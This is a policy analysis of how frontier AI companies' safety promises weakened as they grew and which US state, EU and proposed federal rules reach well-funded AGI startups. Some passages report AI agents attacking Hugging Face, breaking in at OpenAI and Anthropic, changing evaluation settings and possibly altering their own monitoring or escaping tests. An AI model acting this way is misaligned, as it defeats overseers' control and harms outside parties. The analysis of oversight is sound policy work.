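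OpenAI had planned to end its non-profit's control of the company, but it changed course in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee with the power to stop a model's release. This is the clearest case in these histories of a safety promise surviving because outsiders had the legal power to defend it. But OpenAI's leaders can still override the Safety Advisory Group, a separate internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power.

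The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival has had no clear test. Anthropic probably fits the charter's description of that rival best, since it has the highest safety rating and one of the two strongest public models, yet OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI could argue that AGI is not close enough or that Anthropic doesn't share its values. It can always argue this because the charter names no outside judge.

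### Anthropic

Anthropic began designing its main governance protection while it was small. In 2021 it wrote an early version of an oversight committee into its first investment documents, and in 2023 it gave a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees would choose a majority of the company's directors within four years. The trustees would stay out of daily business but could make sure, for example, that managers tested future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might reach the market first.

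Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises as the trust gains influence.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the board works after the listing. The trust chooses three of the seven directors. The other shareholders choose three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control must agree to that director's appointment or removal.

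Anthropic has therefore formally kept its promise of a board majority, but the founders can block the choice that would create it. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust mentioned no such veto. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove most of them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

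Anthropic's best-known promise was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. In earlier versions, Anthropic also warned that it might loosen the rules if rivals didn't follow similar ones.

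The policy led Anthropic to develop classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. It activated these stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

Version 3.0 replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry measures, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

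| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
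| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row shows the gap in the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, and neither can be sure how careful all its competitors are, so the promises to delay may rarely apply. They are also least likely to apply in a close race, when, according to the models discussed earlier, labs are most tempted to cut corners.

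Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was that tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Another reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness.

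Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

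Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer might make the world less safe by pausing alone, because the most careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down in response. In Gan's race model they do, and a single lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic may still be right about its actual rivals, but nobody has measured how they would react.

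GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. The main risk it identifies is that other developers will use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases an outside reviewer must examine a nearly complete version. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic (2026) later gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic has replaced part of a promise about its actions with more information about its risks.

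*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a serious test that the new system soon faced. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which was the threshold in its policy. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

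Anthropic made this disclosure in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Going public therefore gave outsiders safety information they might otherwise have received later. But reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's plans at that point include more security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour.

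On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but still rejects halting it, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

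The pause is good evidence against the idea that public shareholders immediately force a company to put speed first. But it is narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered training as well as release. Stopping general release doesn't remove the risks of using a model internally, and Anthropic can end the pause when it chooses.

### xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. When he announced the company that July, its stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk argued that a sufficiently curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting. This was a theory of why xAI's systems would be safe, but it didn't commit the company to any test or safeguard.

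xAI started as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which required it to consider its effect on society. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August.

xAI began with a duty to consider society and is now part of a publicly traded rocket company. It merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk argued that AI would need more electricity than the Earth could easily supply, so SpaceX should put data centres in orbit. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion, CBS News reports.

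In the summer of 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Its reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The merger with SpaceX probably doesn't explain most of this fall. Reviewers also criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children, and that scandal began before the merger. The institute had also added indicators on major incidents and military use, both of which could count against xAI. The company is a challenger rather than an incumbent, so its record shows that promises can weaken even when a company hasn't succeeded at the frontier.

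### Startups that large companies absorbed

A startup's promises can also lose their force if its people leave. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. It made a chatbot called Pi and raised about $1.5 billion. In July 2023 Inflection, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, promised the White House that it would test models for dangerous abilities before release.

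Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees in March 2024 and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection continued under new management and began adapting models for businesses. In May, it signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework. Inflection isn't on METR's list of companies with such frameworks, though the pledge may have mattered less once the company stopped trying to build frontier models.

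Adept, founded in 2022, built AI agents that could operate ordinary software. It argued that helping people with practical tasks was the safest route to general intelligence, but made no well-known promise to pause or to submit to outside checks. In June 2024, Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired much of its staff, including its chief executive, David Luan.

In both cases, the original company kept its legal duties and the large company got most of the people. Microsoft didn't take on Inflection's duty to balance profit against a public purpose when it hired Suleyman. The move to a larger company doesn't necessarily make the work less safe, because Microsoft and Amazon have since published safety frameworks and have far more staff to carry them out. But outsiders who want the researchers to keep the startup's original promises have nobody to hold responsible.

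A large company can also be blamed for harms linked to a startup's product after the same kind of deal. In August 2024, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and licensed its technology without buying the business. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers included lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to deaths and self-harm in their assessment of Google DeepMind.

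Some of today's startups could go the same way, given Meta's interest in SSI and Nvidia's in Reflection AI. Either startup's safety promises would be more useful if its investors and any future buyer agreed to honour them.

### Does growth weaken safety promises?

The main evidence that safety commitments weaken as startups grow comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both made ambitious promises when they were small and loosened them after raising much more money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a company's public purpose comes when it "becomes costly". Pausing development becomes harder as a company grows, because a pause affects more customers and investors and the company has larger computing bills to cover.

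But the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The table compares the four companies, using their published frameworks and the institute's findings.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold a model back, or add protections, if it neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready | February 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers do the same | Startup that Google bought in 2014 |
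| OpenAI | 2023: release no model that still posed a high risk after safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | Startup that became an incumbent |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that posed a critical risk | By June 2026: a weaker promise to pause | Research group inside a large company |
| Anthropic | 2023: neither train nor deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | February 2026: delay only in certain competitive conditions | Startup that became an incumbent |

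All four companies loosened their promises, so this comparison gives no sign that former startups are more likely to do so. The dates make it hard to blame Anthropic for starting the trend. One of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Google DeepMind had made its framework conditional on what rivals did a year earlier, and OpenAI ten months earlier. Anthropic's change could still have done particular harm, because other companies had treated its policy as a model.

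The institute has campaigned for years for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, and several reviewers share its concerns. That matters for the institute's judgement of how harmful the changes are, but less for whether they happened, because three of the four are plain from the companies' own documents.

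Competition is one likely common cause. Each company now reserves the right to do less on safety if its rivals do, so each of the four could keep going because the other three haven't stopped. Politics is another likely cause, since Anthropic and Google both pointed to governments' growing interest in winning the AI race.

The companies' models were also getting closer to the danger thresholds. In 2023 a promise to stop at a threshold was easy to make, because no model was near one. By early 2026 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its models were close to several, and said it was rewriting its policy before reaching the higher levels. This explanation fits Google DeepMind and Meta as well as the former startups. It suggests that a small company with a breakthrough might abandon its promises sooner than a rich company that is years behind.

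Growth also weakens some promises more than others. In the week it published version 3.0, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on military use. OpenAI removed its cap on profits but kept its non-profit in control. Both companies still have higher safety ratings than most of their rivals, though a high rating doesn't show that a company has kept its promises. Meta, for example, rose from sixth to fourth in the index after weakening its promise to pause.

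Amodei makes a more positive case for growth, arguing that a successful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports this argument. But the weaker promises spread too, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

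### What the record predicts for today's startups

Four company histories are too few to estimate how often growth weakens promises. A simple rule for small samples estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened, then dividing by the number of chances it had plus two. Four weakened promises out of four would give a 5 in 6 chance that a fifth company would weaken its promise too. But the four companies were watching one another and facing the same politics. If their changes count as a single event, the chance falls to 2 in 3. Neither figure deserves much weight, and neither separates the effect of growth from the effect of competition.

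There is also no control group. A fair test would need similar startups that made the same promises and didn't grow. Inflection and Adept are poor substitutes because they lost most of their staff within about two years. Companies that refused to compromise might also have failed before anyone studied them. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, so they had no comparable promise to weaken, and counting broken promises would make them look better than Anthropic.

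The histories are more useful for showing which promises are fragile. The table lists who could change each one.

| Promise | Who could change or ignore it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics board for DeepMind | Google | No public record of any decision |
| Control by OpenAI's non-profit | OpenAI's board, under the eye of two attorneys general | Survived, with changes |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | OpenAI's board and investors, under the eye of the same officials | Ended in 2025 |
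| A board majority for Anthropic's trust | A large majority of shareholders | Survived, but the founders can block the deciding director |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Now depends on competitors |
| xAI's duty to consider society | xAI's owners | Ended by 2024 |

Promises about who controls a company have lasted better than promises to stop work, perhaps because a company can't change them without involving shareholders or public officials. Outside enforcement didn't preserve every promise, though. The cap on OpenAI's profits ended under the same officials who defended its non-profit.

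SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities looks fragile because no outsider can enforce it and SSI has given no test for whether safety is ahead. Sutskever's doubts about the plan to build superintelligence without releasing other products first are a reason to expect further changes, but a change of plan needn't make the company less safe. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines have not published a promise to pause, so analysts will have little to compare their later behaviour with.

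A startup can most easily make a lasting safety commitment before it needs its next large investment. It could state what test result would stop a training run, and write into its investment contracts that an outside body must approve any change to that rule, so new investors would know the terms when they bought their shares. However, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023 and couldn't make the dismissal last, so an outside body would also need the support of the company's employees.

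## Which companies do laws and voluntary commitments reach?

A startup that trains a very large model has legal duties in California before it releases anything, and it will have similar duties in New York and Illinois from January 2027. But all three states reserve their most demanding rules, and their fines, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union has no revenue test, but its rules depend mainly on whether a company has put a model on the European market. A well-funded startup with no sales and no product can therefore do a lot of risky work before it has to tell anyone.

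### How the laws define a frontier developer

Industry and governments mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. They disagree about how to recognise them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses computing power to determine which companies it covers. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the law covers a company once training begins, even if it never releases the model.

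A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Google DeepMind therefore qualifies through Google's revenue, regardless of its own.

New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

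The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Act also defines the most capable models by comparison with the best in existence, and lets the European Commission change the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the fuller duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
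|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | 72 hours | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | "Without undue delay" | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

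The three states can impose these fines only on large developers. The EU can fine a company with no sales, because its maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

### What each group has to do

The American laws ask fairly little of a frontier developer below the revenue threshold.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
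| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | |
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Yes | |
| Let safety staff report dangers to the authorities | Yes, in California and Illinois | |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | | Yes |
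| Register with the state and name major owners | | Yes, in New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | | Yes, in Illinois from 2028 |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but no safety test results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers must publish this information on their websites, whereas the EU's rules require similar disclosures to regulators. Under the European approach, the public learns less, but officials can see material that a company would not publish.

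The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In all three states, the theft of the weights of a startup's best model would count only if it led to death, injury or a much larger disaster. Loss of control of a model counts only if it injures or kills someone. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

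Under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion in property losses that counts as a catastrophe. The agents' interference with OpenAI's own computers on 19 July is a closer case, because they changed the settings of an evaluation. If the same thing happened at a startup, its managers would have to judge for themselves whether it was serious enough to report.

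The laws also regulate internal use mainly at large companies. A large company's safety framework must cover the dangers of using a model inside the company, including the danger that it gets around oversight, and the company must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments. A smaller developer has no such duty, so the state will learn about its internal models only if it reports an incident or an employee comes forward.

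None of the three states exempts commercial research. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The other exceptions concern release. A company has not "deployed" a model if it gives it to outsiders mainly for evaluation or, in Illinois, for research. But selling a model to a few approved partners, as Reflection AI does with its hacking tool, would count as deployment if the model was large enough.

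The EU's AI Act has a much broader exception, for research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. A non-binding introductory passage suggests that purely internal use is usually outside the rules too, if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. But the same passage adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so it could support arguments for or against covering internal use of those models.

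### A startup with $2 billion and no revenue

Suppose a startup has $2 billion, no revenue and no product. It works in all three states and trains a language model with 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, or 7% of the startup's money, and with 30,000 chips it takes a little over three months.

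If the startup used exactly 10²⁶ operations to train its model, it would be just outside the American laws, because each applies only above that number. But fine-tuning counts towards the total, so the first attempt to make the model follow instructions would bring the startup under these laws.

| Stage | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model above 10²⁶ | Report incidents, protect safety staff, avoid misleading statements | Report incidents, avoid misleading statements | Same as California, with a shorter deadline | Notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model there |
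| Using the model internally | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more | Probably nothing more, though lawyers could dispute this |
| Releasing the model | Publish basic facts | Publish basic facts | Publish basic facts | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| The year after revenue passes $500 million | Framework and risk summaries | The same, plus registration | The same, plus registration and yearly audits | No change |

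If an incident in California posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the startup would have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But it would face no fine in any of the three states if it failed to report.

The protection for employees is easier to enforce. In California, an employee punished for reporting a catastrophic danger could sue the startup, ask a judge to stop the retaliation and recover legal fees. Once the employee showed that the report contributed to the punishment, the startup would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

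This protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. At a lab with a safety team, these people are fairly easy to identify. SSI has described safety and capabilities as one joint project, so the protection could cover either most of its researchers or very few. Researchers it doesn't cover could still rely on California's general law for people who report illegal conduct, but dangerous research isn't necessarily illegal.

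The startup also wouldn't have to tell any of the three states that it had become a frontier developer. Registration in New York and Illinois applies only to large developers. A company could therefore be working with a model above California's threshold without state officials knowing to expect incident reports from it.

The EU goes further in one respect by requiring a company that plans to sell its model there to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations. The company may know this before the run starts, because it has to book the chips in advance. But a startup with no plan to sell its model in Europe is probably not a "provider" under the Act and so would not have to notify the Commission.

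If the startup released the model in the EU, it would immediately have the full duties for systemic-risk models. It would have to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it found and protect the weights from theft. In the American states, it could release the same model with little more than a description of its languages and uses. It would not have to publish a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. If it launched a very successful product in January 2027, that requirement would begin in January 2028 at the earliest.

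Under New York's original law, this startup's $140 million run would have made it a large developer. The New York State Senate's earlier bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law replaced spending with revenue to match California. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change simplified matters for companies that operate in both states, but it moved the startups with the most money and the fewest customers into the lighter tier.

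The revenue test would probably also have missed Anthropic in 2024, when its Claude 3 Opus was one of the best models in the world, because the company's revenue the year before was, by press estimates, far less than $500 million.

### Would the laws cover today's startups?

Thinking Machines' Inkling is almost certainly too small for the American laws to cover. It uses about 41 billion parameters for each token, and the usual estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Pre-training would therefore have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers are known to use. Reaching the EU threshold would have required about 41 trillion tokens, which is more plausible.

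Reflection AI could cross the American threshold soon. It rents roughly 39,000 chips from SpaceX. At the speed assumed in the example, that many chips would take about 74 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and Reflection's are faster. SSI should also be able to cross the threshold once its new Nvidia systems are running, if it hasn't already. Neither company would be a large developer unless it also had $500 million in revenue.

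A sale to a larger company could immediately bring a startup under the fuller rules. Nvidia's revenue doesn't count towards SSI's while Nvidia has only a minority stake that gives it no control. If Nvidia bought Reflection AI, which the two companies have reportedly discussed, Nvidia's revenue would count towards Reflection's, and Reflection's frontier models would come under those rules.

Discovery Loop is harder for these laws to reach because it mostly coordinates models that other companies have trained. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company that runs thousands of agents on someone else's model might never meet that threshold. Its agents could still change their own monitoring software or escape from a test. The legal duties would then fall on the model's original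 developer, which might not know about the incident.

Ineffable Intelligence could fall outside all three states' definitions of a frontier model, however much computing power it uses. The definitions require a model to have been "trained on a broad data set", but Ineffable wants its systems to learn mainly from their own experience. A regulator might argue that this experience forms a broad data set, but the wording suits language models much better. The EU's definition depends more on how general a model's abilities are, so it would cover Ineffable's systems more easily.

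### Voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments reach even fewer startups. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Four more joined later. The 20 signatories include the three incumbents, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, but none of the six startups in FutureSearch's forecasts. Only Reflection AI existed when the companies first signed, so the other five could not have signed then. Small companies were able to join, since Inflection AI and the coding startup Magic both did.

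The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a standard way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its early signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI were not on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories. They had little reason to sign, because none of them was then selling a large general-purpose model in Europe.

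Signing is a poor guide to how careful a company is, since companies with very different safety ratings have signed both documents, but it does give outsiders a written promise to check. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same limitation, and its five AI developers are likewise all incumbents or challengers.

### Government testing and investigations

The US government also deals mainly with companies that are about to release a strong model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. By 2026, the Trump administration was also "regularly preventing frontier model releases" without specifying its criteria, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

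ARI wants clearer rules, so it has a reason to stress how arbitrary the current system is. But if its description is right, the government has more power over releases than any of the state laws provide. That power does not reach a company like SSI, which has nothing to release. A blocked model can also remain in use inside the company that built it. Unspecified criteria are a particular problem for a startup nearing its first launch, which can't plan safety testing around a standard it hasn't seen.

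Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission could open formal investigations of the two leading incumbents, OpenAI and Anthropic, that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the law's research exception exempted such testing.

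If the exception covers OpenAI's tests, it would also cover almost everything SSI does, because all of SSI's known work is research. If the Commission decides that it can investigate such tests, its argument might still depend on OpenAI and Anthropic selling models in Europe, so the decision would not necessarily apply to a startup that has never released anything.

Officials have focused on OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they admitted what had happened, which gives startups another reason to keep quiet about their failed tests. Mandatory reporting would weaken this incentive, but only if companies faced a penalty for failing to report.

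The British government owns a stake in the startup Ineffable Intelligence through its Sovereign AI fund, which invests in AI companies in the UK. The government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It originally set up both bodies within the same department.

The government gains as an investor if Ineffable grows quickly and becomes a British rival to the American labs, but as an overseer it might have to recommend a delay that would lower the value of its investment. Officials could also be slow to publicise a problem at a company whose success they had promised.

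But the stake could also make oversight easier. The institute has generally relied on developers' agreement for access to their models, and Ineffable has no product that outsiders could test for themselves. The fund could make regular testing a condition of its money, much as Nvidia looked at SSI's research before investing. The government could help by publishing the safety terms of the deal and letting the institute report its findings to someone other than the fund. Otherwise, the public will struggle to tell whether the investment gives the government more control over Ineffable or a reason to protect it.

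### Should governments regulate companies or models?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments decide whether to regulate a company based on the company itself rather than its models. One illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper leaves open what these companies would have to do, which could range from publishing basic information to accepting inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

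They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. A hundred copies of a small model working together might be more dangerous than one large model, but a threshold applied to each model separately would miss them.

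Training compute is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include compute used to create artificial training data or run failed experiments. SB 53 counts compute used for later modifications to a model, but that does not settle every such case.

Two of their questions apply directly to AGI startups. One is what happens if a model keeps learning after release, as SSI's model is rumoured to do. If all of its later use counts as training, the model might eventually cross any threshold, even if it learned very little. The other is how to treat a model that needs little computing power because an AI system found a more efficient design. Discovery Loop hopes to make improvements of this kind, and if it succeeds, its new model might fall below the threshold.

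Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that could stop a training run. A rule for companies can cover all of these. It can also require regular reports on new abilities, so nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a "new" one.

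Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly reply that the thresholds give regulators early warning. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could use training resources to track which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what their next models could do. This let them prepare before a model was finished and concentrate on large companies. Caputo also thinks that recent changes in training are undermining this approach, but a test that works before training starts is still a major advantage with a secretive startup, which has no revenue or test results to go by.

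Better accounting of cost and compute could solve some of these problems. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles that would make thresholds harder to game and more consistent between countries. One aim is to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. For example, if safety training counted towards a threshold, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to do less of it.

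The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by the abilities that the laws are meant to address. This would target danger more directly than thresholds based on money or computing power. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies might then avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Many abilities also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Independent testing could make it harder for companies to avoid finding dangerous abilities, but someone would still have to decide which companies to test.

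Companies might evade a spending threshold by dividing their research among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts already know how to disregard such divisions in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that attempts would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. The state laws address this by counting affiliates, but they don't cover an incumbent that pays for risky research at a startup it doesn't control. Large technology companies already own minority stakes in several startups.

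A more serious objection is that a cheap model could be dangerous too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule for the biggest spenders would not be enough if many companies could build models that help people make biological weapons. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

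For AGI startups, this objection is stronger than they allow. They criticise compute thresholds partly because a better method might need less computing power, but it would probably need less money too. If SSI found a way to train a frontier model for $50 million, it could fall below both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. Regulating companies avoids many of the difficulties of defining a model, but a spending threshold still depends on dangerous work being expensive.

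### Comparing the possible thresholds

Whether a rule measures revenue or spending matters more for these startups than whether it covers companies or models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, uses both measures. A company would count as a large frontier developer only if it had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

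| Test for the fuller duties | The example startup |
|---|---|
| The three state laws: over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Outside |
| New York's original law: over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Inside |
| FRONTIER Act: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over three years | Outside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year in research and development | Outside, unless it spends more than half its money in one year |
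| EU AI Act: over 10²⁵ operations | Inside once it puts the model on the EU market |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would probably cover Reflection AI. The company leases computing power from SpaceX for $1.8 billion a year, and it would meet the threshold if it used at least about 56% of that power for research and development. The threshold would probably not cover Discovery Loop, which has raised $1.2 billion in total.

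The revenue threshold matters for Thinking Machines, whose annual sales have passed $100 million. If it trained a large enough model and spent $1 billion over three years, it would have the fuller duties under the federal bill but not under the state laws. Without sales, SSI would not have those duties under either, even if it spent all $8 billion.

The federal bill would impose more on the smaller developers it covers than state laws do. Any frontier developer that broke the bill's reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. A developer would also have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. For a startup without revenue, these changes would matter more than a slightly lower revenue threshold.

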